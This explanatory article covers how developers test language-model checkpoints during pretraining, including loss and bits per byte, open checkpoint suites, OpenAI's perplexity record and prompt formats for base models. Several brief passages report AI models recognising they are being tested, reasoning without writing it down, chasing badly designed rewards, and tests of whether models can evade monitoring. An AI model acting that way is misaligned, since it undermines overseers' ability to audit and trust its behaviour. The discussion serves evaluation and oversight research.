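# Evaluating Partly Trained Language Models: What Tests During Pretraining Measure and What They Leave Out

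## What a checkpoint is and what can be asked of it

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers train it for weeks or months on a very large body of writing and save copies of the unfinished model along the way. Each copy is called a checkpoint, or by some developers a snapshot. A checkpoint runs like any other model, so its developers can test it long before training ends, and outsiders can too if the developers publish it.

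### Prediction and the training run

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "Paris". To write text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

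Training repeats one small step a great many times. The model receives a batch of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. The loss measures how bad those predictions were: it is low where the model gave high probability to the token that actually followed. A calculation then finds, for each of the model's adjustable numbers (its weights, or parameters), which way to nudge it so that the loss on that batch would fall. In its simplest form the update is

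$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \, g_t$$

where $w_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the nudge. The optimizers in common use also keep running averages of past gradients, but the learning rate does the same job in them. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, used batches of about 2.1 million tokens, so a run over 300 billion tokens took 143,000 steps.

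Developers save checkpoints mainly so that they can resume training after a hardware failure. In *LLM360 K2*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 65 billion parameters on 480 graphics processors working in lockstep. If any one of them failed, they had to swap in a spare machine and restart the whole job from the latest checkpoint. Testing a checkpoint requires only its weights, but restarting training cleanly also requires the optimizer's running averages. In *LLM360*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) did not save those averages for their smaller model Amber, and they suspect that this caused the loss to become invalid on four of the 360 chunks of training data.

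### From pretraining to post-training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage, and it uses trillions of tokens of mostly raw text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe an openly documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). They pretrained the 7-billion-parameter version on 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages. Mid-training then used 100 billion tokens of selected material, with a lot of code, mathematics and question-answering. A third stage used 50 billion tokens, rich in long documents, to extend the length of text the model can handle. Pretraining accounted for more than 97% of the training tokens, according to Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B*.

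Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has not been trained to act as an assistant. Post-training teaches it to act as one, first through fine-tuning on example responses, then through training on preferred and dispreferred answers, and finally through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

Mid-training is the newest and least settled of these stages. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), on the preceding Ai2 models, describes it as a way to add knowledge and patch weak capabilities late in the run. In *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an Italian model, Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues put the long-document stage before mid-training. Liu, Tan and colleagues gave K2 a single second stage of 69 billion tokens, in which the share of mathematics rose from 1% to 40%. Mid-training also overlaps with post-training. About 6% of Olmo 3's mid-training data consists of instructions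 with responses, and another 8% of written-out reasoning, which Ettinger and colleagues included to prepare the model for post-training. So base checkpoints from before and after mid-training in the same run may differ in how they respond to a request as well as in how much they know.

### Why a halfway checkpoint is not a finished model

A checkpoint taken 3 trillion tokens into a longer run is usually worse than a model from a run planned for 3 trillion tokens, partly because of the learning rate.

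Developers raise the learning rate quickly over the first couple of thousand steps and later lower it, which is called learning-rate decay. Liu, Tan and colleagues trained K2's main stage on a cosine schedule that falls to a tenth of the peak rate, and at the halfway point the rate is still 55% of the peak. Other developers hold the rate constant for most of the run and lower it only at the end. A high rate lets the weights change a lot but also keeps them fluctuating around good values. When the rate falls, the weights settle and scores tend to jump. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese models, describes branches split off from one run, with decay ending at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. In every branch, scores rose quickly once decay began. Because of this effect, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), who wanted to compare training lengths fairly in *EvoLM*, trained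 over 100 small models through complete decay instead of using intermediate checkpoints.

A decay branch gives the best estimate of where a run stands, but each one requires extra training. Ettinger and colleagues ran branches at regular intervals for their 7-billion-parameter model. Doing the same for their 32-billion-parameter model would have taken too much compute, so they averaged the weights of four checkpoints taken 1,000 steps apart, which cancels some of the noise. Averaging seems to work well. *WSM* (2025) compared averaged checkpoints with real decay runs at five points between 2 and 10 trillion tokens and found that their scores stayed close. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on a model from Nvidia, reports that single checkpoints' scores were noisy from step to step while the learning rate was constant, and that averaged checkpoints outperformed single ones by less once the rate began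 to decay. A published mid-run score may thus come from a raw checkpoint, an averaged one or a decayed branch, and a reader needs to know which before comparing two scores.

The other reason is that a halfway checkpoint hasn't been trained on the selected late material, and a small amount of it can raise scores a lot. Ettinger and colleagues ran short trials, called microanneals, in which they trained a checkpoint on 10 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the full run, while lowering the learning rate. Typically half the tokens came from a candidate dataset and half from the web. A trial with one mathematics dataset raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, by 38 points. The researchers measured that gain from the score before the trial, so it combines the effects of the data and the learning-rate decay. Either way, a poor mathematics score in mid-run is weak evidence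 that the finished model will be poor at mathematics.

### Prediction, capability and propensity

An evaluator can measure three distinct things about a checkpoint: how well it predicts text, what it can do when prompted well, and what it tends to do.

A base model given the prompt "Question 1. What is 17 + 25?" may well write "Question 2. What is 34 + 19?" and keep listing questions, because it is continuing what looks like an exam paper. If three solved sums come before the prompt, each with the word "Answer" and the right number, the same weights may produce 42. The model could do the sum all along, but when given a bare question, it tended to write more of the exam.

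Prediction is the easiest of the three to measure. The tester takes text that was kept out of training and computes the held-out loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each next token. A model could have a low loss on exam papers and still not answer any of the arithmetic problems in them, because exam papers often contain problems without answers.

Testing capability takes more choices. The solved sums in the example form a few-shot prompt. A tester can also skip the writing altogether and check whether the model finds "42" more probable than "41" or "52", which is answer ranking. With a model that can write full solutions, the tester may sample several and count the problem as solved if any one is correct; pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k tries. The general name for all such means of bringing out what a model can do, including tools and extra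 fine-tuning, is elicitation. (A linear probe is something else: a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to see what information they carry, whether or not the model uses it.)

A model can fail a capability test because it lacks the ability or because the test did not bring the ability out, and the second possibility is a constant worry early in training. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, wanted to use a creativity test that asks for a set of very different words, but the earliest checkpoints could hardly follow the prompt. So the researchers supplied ten words and computed the probability the model assigned to each of the 120 possible groups of three. *No Second Run* (2026) addresses the same problem by scoring each checkpoint under every available test protocol and keeping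 the highest result, because the ranking of the protocols on HumanEval, a programming test, changed over the run. This guards against underestimating a model, but the highest of several noisy scores will also be slightly inflated.

Propensity means what a model tends to do when it has a choice. For a base model, this depends heavily on what kind of document the prompt looks like. A model that follows a sum with more questions when the prompt looks like an exam paper would probably answer the same sum in a transcript of a tutoring session. Any tendency measured in a checkpoint therefore partly reflects the prompt. Post-training also aims to change these tendencies, whereas it mostly aims to build on existing capabilities. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, describe their base model as a foundation from which post-training should easily elicit reasoning and tool use. A mid-run test of propensity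 is therefore less direct evidence about the finished assistant than a mid-run test of capability.

### The decisions that depend on tests

Developers use mid-run tests to make practical decisions. The most common is to continue training, which requires only light testing. For example, Ciarfaglia and colleagues evaluated early EngGPT2 checkpoints on only a few core measures, to check that training was stable and the model was improving.

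Developers sometimes return to an earlier checkpoint when training goes wrong. Liu, Tan and colleagues saw many sudden jumps in K2's loss. Most were harmless because their training code capped the size of each update. But some lasted more than 100 steps and worsened evaluation results. To get past these "malignant" spikes, they resumed training from an earlier checkpoint. They did this twice on a large scale.

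Choosing or changing the data mix takes the most testing. For mathematics alone, Ettinger and colleagues evaluated 25 sources in 80 microanneals. They then ran five major rounds of full-length trials with candidate mixes of 100 billion tokens, and briefly instruction-tuned the resulting models to see whether the gains remained. According to Ai2's model card, some of these trials started from a checkpoint at 2 trillion tokens, well before the main stage was over.

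Developers also have to decide when to begin decay and when to stop training. The LLM-jp developers chose, from three decayed branches, the one that ended at 6.3 trillion tokens as the final model of their first phase. The decision to stop depends largely on diminishing returns. Qi and colleagues found that a model with 1 billion parameters gained about six percentage points on short language tests between 20 and 80 billion tokens of training, and less than one point from the next 80 billion. In all of these cases, the deciding evidence was loss or a capability score, not what the model tended to do.

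### The open training runs

Outsiders can study this only where developers publish their checkpoints, and few do. Liu, Qiao and colleagues observed in 2023 that developers were releasing newer and more capable models with less and less of their training history. Most outside research relies on a few open training runs.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens in main stage | Released checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
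| Pythia | 8 sizes, 70 million to 12 billion | 300 billion | 154 per model: step 0, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and every 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens) |
| Amber (LLM360) | 6.7 billion | 1.26 trillion | 360, about 3.5 billion tokens apart |
| CrystalCoder (LLM360) | 6.7 billion | 1.4 trillion, in three stages | 143 |
| K2 Diamond (LLM360) | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 120 from the main stage, about 12 billion tokens apart, and 20 from the second |
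| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | 4 to 5 trillion for the three smaller sizes | nominally at least every 1,000 steps (about 4.2 billion tokens for the 7-billion model) |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | 5.93 and 5.5 trillion | about every 4 billion tokens for the 7-billion model; all three base-model stages |

Pythia is the oldest of these and the weakest by current standards, but it has the cleanest design. All eight sizes trained on the same text in the same order, so researchers can compare a small and a large model at the same step and know that both had identical training data. In other suites, models at the same step may have trained on different amounts of text. The larger Olmo 3 model used batches twice the size of the smaller one's, so *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) pairs step 1,000 of the larger model with step 2,000 of the smaller, both at about 8.4 billion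 tokens.

The spacing between checkpoints limits which changes a researcher can see. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that Pythia models begin to learn correct word forms, such as plurals and tenses, by about 100 million tokens. This is between steps 32 and 64, and it is visible only because Pythia's early checkpoints are so close together. Olmo 3's first checkpoint after the untrained model comes at about 4.2 billion tokens, long after the change would have started. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives an even wider interval, roughly 210 billion tokens, for Apertus-8B, another open model.

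The published spacing is not always exact either. Ai2's *OLMo* code repository says OLMo 2 checkpoints are available at least every 1,000 steps, but Neelectric, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found in a rough count that seven were missing and a few were at irregular steps. Ai2 later produced a finer set for the smallest OLMo 2 model, with one checkpoint every 1,000 steps for the first 37,000. These came from a new run from the same starting weights, and Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* page warns that they are not identical to the original, because large training runs do not repeat exactly even with the same settings.

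## Prediction loss on text the model has not seen

Held-out loss is the cheapest test of a checkpoint. Nobody has to write questions, choose a prompt or grade answers. For a held-out text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the average negative log-probability $L$ and the perplexity derived from it are

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

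$L$ goes by several names, including cross-entropy loss and log-perplexity. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

The loss $L$ is easier to interpret as a probability, because $e^{-L}$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. If log-perplexity is in nats, 0.99 corresponds to a probability of about 0.37 and 0.76 to about 0.47. Very low probabilities lower the geometric mean sharply. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 once and 0.1 the next time has an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3.

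The gain from 0.37 to 0.47 multiplies with each token, so the better model gives a 1,000-token passage a probability roughly $10^{100}$ times higher. A compression program can use a model's predictions to store text, with few bits for likely tokens and many for unlikely ones, which is why some researchers call language models compressors. The passage would take about 1,430 bits with the first model and 1,100 with the second.

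The loss is also an average over tokens, so two checkpoints with the same loss may make their mistakes in different places. Much of a computer program, for example, consists of closing brackets and repeated names that any decent model predicts correctly, and the few tokens that depend on understanding the program count no more than the rest.

### Tokenizers, test text and bits per byte

The tokenizer and test text stay the same within a single run, so a reader can compare the losses of its checkpoints fairly well after allowing for the drop that comes with learning-rate decay. Comparing models from different developers is harder.

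Suppose two models assign exactly the same probability to a file of 1,000 bytes, at a total cost of 250 nats. One tokenizer cuts the file into 250 tokens and the other, whose tokens are longer, into 200. The first model then has a loss of 1.0 and the second a loss of 1.25, though neither predicts the file any better. Dividing by the number of bytes $B$ instead of the number of tokens removes the discrepancy:

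$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{N L}{B \ln 2}$$

Both models come out at 0.36.

Bits per byte doesn't make losses on different texts comparable. Code, for example, is more repetitive than news articles and so easier to predict. Loss also depends on the training data. Doubling the share of code in pretraining will probably lower a model's loss on code without improving the model much at anything else. If copies of the test text leak into the training data, the loss falls because the model has memorized them.

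Private text is less likely to have leaked into the training data. According to Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools for tracking training runs, OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 on its internal code because models often encounter public test questions, or close variants of them, during training.

### OpenAI's record of successive models

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They cover 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5, tested on a held-out set from the company's internal code. Because the figures compare successive models rather than checkpoints within one run, they show how OpenAI's base models improved over four years, but not how far into a training run any ability appears.

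Pachocki associates particular levels of loss with particular abilities. The typical probabilities below follow from his figures if they are in nats.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Model | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 0.37 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation; basis of the original ChatGPT |
| about 0.91 | 0.40 | GPT-4 | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning (writing out intermediate steps) |
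| below 0.8 | above 0.45 | Later models | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 0.47 | A model that Pachocki does not name | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | 0.50 to 0.51 | Future models | Further transformative abilities, not specified |

He also credits GPT-2 with the first consistently coherent paragraphs and GPT-3 with learning from examples in the prompt, but gives no loss for either. He writes that their loss on code would be a poor guide to their general ability because of what they were trained on.

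The window from 0.68 to 0.7 comes from extrapolating recent progress. Pachocki says he doesn't know what abilities will appear in that window and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. He also expects the main current forms of alignment auditing to work less well by then, and models to notice more often that they are being tested or trained. If he is right, tests of what a model tends to do will become less trustworthy as its loss falls.

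Pachocki lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a shared measure. Developers use different test sets and different training data, so their results are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about. It also does not capture progress outside pretraining, most notably chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Nobody knows how much loss even a perfect predictor would have, given that some of the text is unpredictable.

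Not knowing the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach, makes every other number in the record harder to interpret. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.6, but only about an eighth if it were 0.3. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach the floor, but each small drop in loss to bring a bigger jump in ability.

Pachocki concedes that it was not at all clear in advance that the abilities in the table would appear at these levels. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts the account of the mathematical breakthroughs but doubts that it shows a causal link, since nearly everything about the models was improving at once. With so few models, an observer could match any ability that arrived in 2026 to any quantity that changed that year. The record supports a correlation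 between loss and ability, but it can't show that 0.76 in particular mattered.

### The acceleration in 2026

OpenAI's losses barely moved for years and then fell quickly. thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older, and that the steady improvement began with GPT-5.3. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the newer rate and almost three years at the older one.

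The multiple depends on the fit. METR has since given a range of roughly four to ten times, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

The tokenizer may explain some of the flat stretch. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o moved to about 200,000. A larger vocabulary tends to produce longer tokens and so a higher loss per token. One concern, which thezvi reports, is that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If so, GPT-4o and its successors look worse relative to GPT-4 than they should, which would exaggerate the contrast between the slow years and 2026. The tokenizer change would not explain the fall in 2026 itself unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

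The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the broader worry that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small. OpenAI scores every model on the same text, so much of the sampling error from a small set cancels out. The set would create a false break only if it favored the 2026 models in particular. That could happen if OpenAI began to train on much more code like that in the set, and the published figures can't rule this out.

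Even if the acceleration is real, its cause is in dispute. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. As evidence, gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the steep line reflects delayed progress, and its slope is a poor guide to 2027. Pachocki's explanation in the OpenAI post is fairly similar. He attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, though he adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

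Anthropic's figures provide a partial check. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, published them on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Anthropic uses different test data, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, perhaps because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. A catch-up at OpenAI would produce this difference, but it wouldn't explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster, so the backlog is probably only part of the explanation.

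### Loss thresholds for abilities

The idea that abilities appear at certain levels of loss is older than Pachocki's post. By 2024, researchers had compared models of several sizes on 12 datasets and found that pretraining loss predicted scores regardless of model size or the amount of training data. Scores on some tasks improved from the start, but on others they stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, which was the same for all of these tasks.

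If this holds, a large model partway through training and a smaller one further along should perform about equally well when their losses match, provided they trained on the same kind of data. It also gives another reason to discount a flat mathematics score midway through training, because the loss may still be too high for the score to rise.

A threshold of this sort holds only for one tokenizer and one body of text, so other developers can't apply OpenAI's 0.76 to their own training runs. All-or-nothing scoring can also make a gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. Forecasts of test scores from the losses of smaller models have been close on some tasks and off by several percentage points on others, particularly where scores vary a lot between neighboring checkpoints.

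*Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) suggests why loss and test scores go together. It reports benchmark scores for models pretrained on different bodies of text and compares them with a very crude statistic, word-level unigram cross-entropy. This measures how surprising a benchmark's words would be to someone who knew only how often each word occurs in the training text. Models scored higher when this figure was lower, so part of what looks like ability on a standard test is familiarity with its vocabulary. Two models with the same loss on one text could therefore score differently on a benchmark if their training data overlapped with it to different degrees.

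### Equal loss and unequal ability

The research on thresholds concerned base models. Once developers began to put far more effort into post-training, equal loss no longer implied that finished models were equally capable.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the clearest evidence, which comes from Kaplan's reply to Pachocki. Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but their index scores are 127, 142.5 and 149. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

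The comparison is weaker evidence against loss as a measure of base models than it may seem. Such close losses suggest that o1 and o3 started from GPT-4o's base model or one much like it. If so, the 22-point gap measures what post-training and longer reasoning added to similar base models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, and scored 137, which was above GPT-4o but below both reasoning models. Of the two models that OpenAI did not train to reason at length, the one with the lower loss did better, as the older research would predict. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

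Public data also supports this. On the index kept by the research group Epoch AI, o3 scored 147, GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155, all during the period when OpenAI's loss hardly changed. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. Several things changed in those few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation when answering, so the analysis can't separate their effects. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, which is based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

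Conversely, when OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply in 2026, the capability indexes showed no matching break. According to Techkoll's summary, METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that improving at this can raise benchmark results while the base model's loss hardly changes. At OpenAI, the balance between lowering loss and improving the use of output tokens has shifted over time. METR published this as a research note, which receives less review than its full reports.

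A checkpoint's loss gives a developer a fair idea of how much the base model has learned so far, but a much weaker idea of how capable the finished model will be. It is an even poorer guide to how the finished model will tend to behave. To predict text well, a model has to be able to continue both a fraudster's emails and a nurse's notes, and a low average loss over the two doesn't show whether the finished model will act more like the fraudster or the nurse.

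### Development limits tied to loss

Pachocki published the record to propose a limit. In the OpenAI post, he asks developers to agree on common limits, defined by perplexity and other measurements, and to commit not to cross each one until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. One such milestone would be a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble. He wants an industry standard that sets the first limit and specifies what developers must achieve before passing it. He worries most that AI will start making discoveries about pretraining as quickly as it has in mathematics, possibly as soon as 2027, and that alignment and monitoring will not keep pace.

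Loss has two advantages for this purpose. It doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a developer can measure it before post-training begins. It also improves with better algorithms, which a cap on computing power wouldn't account for. That matters more than outsiders had assumed, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train, according to Faisal, far below outside estimates.

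Companies can also compare their models with each other's, at least when they cooperate. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's held-out code and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. thezvi explains that the figures are directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, who announced the result for Microsoft, said that comparisons with other developers might need bits per byte and new test sets. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* raises the question of whether rivals and open-weight developers would accept a shared cap.

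Kaplan supports sharing loss data but thinks a cap on loss alone would fail, because it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. He also expects developers to game the measure once something depends on it, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. A cap on pretraining would also encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can directly teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also reports Anthropic's point that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

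Anthropic has some evidence that larger pretrained models behave better. IT之家 reports these scores from its automated tests for misaligned behavior, where lower is better, in order of increasing model size: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If size were the cause, a cap that pushed developers to use smaller base models and more reinforcement learning could make behavior worse. But Kaplan warns that models' growing awareness of being tested complicates the trend, and he concedes that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down. The lower scores could therefore reflect either better behavior or better recognition of the test.

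Instead of a single cap, Kaplan proposes combining a capability score taken after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also put outside auditors in the companies. Lorica likewise thinks that the share of development work done by AI, and progress in monitoring it, deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. Pachocki's proposal could include most of this, since he asks for limits on "perplexity and other measurements", so the disagreement is largely about how much weight to give loss.

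Any such limit would also need a rule about when to measure. A run whose loss stays just above the limit while the learning rate is high could fall below it within days once decay begins, even if the training plan hasn't changed. Developers could deal with this by measuring the loss on a decayed branch, if they agreed on how to run it.

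## How prompts and samples change as training advances

Every capability test except loss must present questions in some format, and an early checkpoint can handle only a few formats. Developers therefore start with tests that don't require the model to write and move to tests with longer answers as it improves.

One arithmetic problem can serve for all of them. It comes from *BOSE*, a method for testing base models (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025). A football team played 22 games and won 8 more than it lost. How many did it win? The answer is 15, with 7 losses.

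| Test | What the model receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Answer ranking | The problem, followed in turn by 11, 14, 15 and 30 | 15 is the most probable continuation |
| Letter answer | Solved multiple-choice questions, then the problem with options A to D | The letter beside 15 is the most probable |
| Short answer | Solved problems with bare answers, then the problem | The model writes 15 |
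| Worked solution | Problems with full solutions, then the problem | The solution ends in 15 |
| Repeated sampling | The same prompt many times | At least one of k solutions ends in 15 |
| Agent task | A folder of match results and a request to count the wins | The model finds the results and saves the right number |

The tests become informative in roughly this order. *OPEN-1B* (2026) includes scores for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. The model scored 67.5 on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest of four endings to a short passage, and 50.1 on TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers. It scored 26.9 on MMLU, a four-option exam in 57 subjects, when it had to answer with a letter; guessing gives 25. It scored 3.3 on the word problems of GSM8K. So this model could write short answers before it could reliably pick a letter. The four tests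 also differ in difficulty, so format explains only part of the differences in score.

### Ranking possible answers

In answer ranking, the tester appends each candidate answer to the question and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\ell(a) = \sum_{j} \ln p(a_j \mid \text{question}, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

The candidate ending with the highest total log-probability is taken as the model's answer. Each extra token lowers the total, so a long ending can score lower than a short one that fits worse. Testers often correct for this by dividing the total by the number of characters in the ending. Another correction subtracts the log-probability the ending would have without the question, because some phrases are likely whatever the question is.

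Ranking possible answers without showing the model the alternatives resembles ordinary text prediction, and it gives a useful signal very early in training. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of testing 26 models with 2 billion parameters each, at 11 checkpoints between 2 and 100 billion tokens, on 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. By its criteria, a good setup gives scores that rise with training, stand clearly above chance, and rank the models in much the same order from one checkpoint to the next. When setups that differed in only one design choice were compared, this format won 76% of its comparisons, and having the model answer with a letter won 20%.

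The choice of score mattered even more. Suppose the right answer is 15, and one checkpoint gives it a probability of 2% and gives 14 a probability of 4%. A later checkpoint gives them 5% and 6%. Accuracy is zero both times, although the probability of the right answer has more than doubled. In the small models, the probability of the right answer was the better score in 93% of comparisons, and accuracy was better in 6%. In three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 63% and 37%.

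However, answer probability can rise simply because the model has learned that a number below 22 belongs in that place. If the probability of 14 had also risen, from 4% to 10%, the later checkpoint would be better at predicting the kind of number that fits but no better at the arithmetic. Some of the score's appealing smoothness probably comes from its closeness to loss. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a setup could meet all three of their criteria and still measure something narrow.

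These details can change a decision about training data. In one of their comparisons, six Norwegian models differed only in the text they were trained on. Two reasonable-looking setups, which differed in format, scoring and averaging, ranked the six in largely opposite orders, and the best corpus under one was the worst under the other. Therefore, even though answer ranking doesn't require the model to write anything, a poor result can come from the wording of the answers or the correction for length.

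### Answering with a letter

For the letter format, the tester lists the options in the prompt and compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D. This lets the model compare the options, but it also has to connect each one with its label, which small models and models early in training often can't do. A model could strongly associate the football problem with 15 and still spread its probability evenly over the four letters.

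*OLMoE* (2024) describes a model that has about 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion of them for each token. Its letter-answer score on MMLU began to rise only at around 1 trillion tokens. The small OLMo 2 model was still barely above chance after 4 trillion, so when the score starts to rise depends on the model as well as the amount of training. Before that point, a score that stays at chance (25%) is almost no evidence about what the model knows.

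Solved examples in the prompt improve results. In the small models that Qian and colleagues tested, prompts with five examples did better than prompts with none in 70% of comparisons.

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) proposed a testing standard that allows for the difference by letting smaller base models rank the full text of the answers while larger ones answer with letters. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that the OLMo 2 developers ran both versions on the multiple-choice tasks and kept the better result. This is fair to both kinds of model, but it can change the slope of a training curve. If letter answers start to score higher than answer ranking halfway through the run, the reported score climbs faster from that point because the test has changed, whether or not the model is learning any faster.

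In the larger models, letters won 38% of comparisons overall, but 71% of those on whether the ranking of models stayed the same between checkpoints. A compromise format lists the options without labels and then ranks their full text, so the model can compare the alternatives without having to handle letters. For Norwegian, this format came out ahead in the larger models. Qian and colleagues treat their results on scale as suggestive, since they had only three larger models.

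### Writing a short answer

A short-answer question offers no options, so the model has to produce 15 itself. Random guessing rarely succeeds on most factual questions, so even a low score suggests that the model can answer some of them.

Once the model writes out its answers, the scoring program has to extract each answer from the text. It may mark a correct answer wrong because of its form, such as "fifteen" when the program requires digits. Selen Erkan, of the AI company Aleph Alpha, calls this loss of marks a "formatting tax". She recommends teaching the model the format by training a short soft prompt, which is a light kind of fine-tuning.

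A checkpoint might also write 15 and then start a new problem about a team that played 40 games. A program that takes the last number in the text as the answer would record 40. Luan and colleagues prevent this by stopping the model as soon as it writes "Problem:", the heading of each problem in their prompt.

### Worked solutions and the prompts for Ling 2.0

A worked solution gives the model room for intermediate steps. For example, if wins and losses total 22 and wins exceed losses by 8, the model can add the two equations to find that twice the wins is 30. Code tests work in a similar way, except that the tester runs the program to check whether it works. Both kinds of test show whether a model can keep its reasoning correct over many tokens, but they may be nearly useless for a small model even after trillions of training tokens, as the OLMo 2 score of 3.3 on GSM8K illustrates.

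The developers of Ling 2.0, a Chinese family of open models with up to 1 trillion parameters, adapted their tests to this problem. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that they checked whether each benchmark's scores were stable over training and agreed with performance after post-training. They kept the benchmarks that met both criteria and rewrote the others using Luan and colleagues' methods.

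Prompts that call for written answers are rewritten with fewer instructions. A typical prompt for a finished assistant tells it to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, which a base model hasn't learned to do on request. The adapted prompt instead shows the format through several solved problems, each with the heading "Problem:", a solution that begins with a short cue to think step by step, and a last line with the answer in a box. The football problem comes last with its solution left blank, so the most natural continuation is a solution in the same style.

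Testers rewrite multiple-choice questions as fill-in-the-blank sentences. They compare the probability of "The capital of China is Beijing" with that of the same sentence ending in "Shanghai", instead of asking the model which letter stands for the capital of China. This is answer ranking again, but it joins the question and answer into the kind of sentence common in pretraining text.

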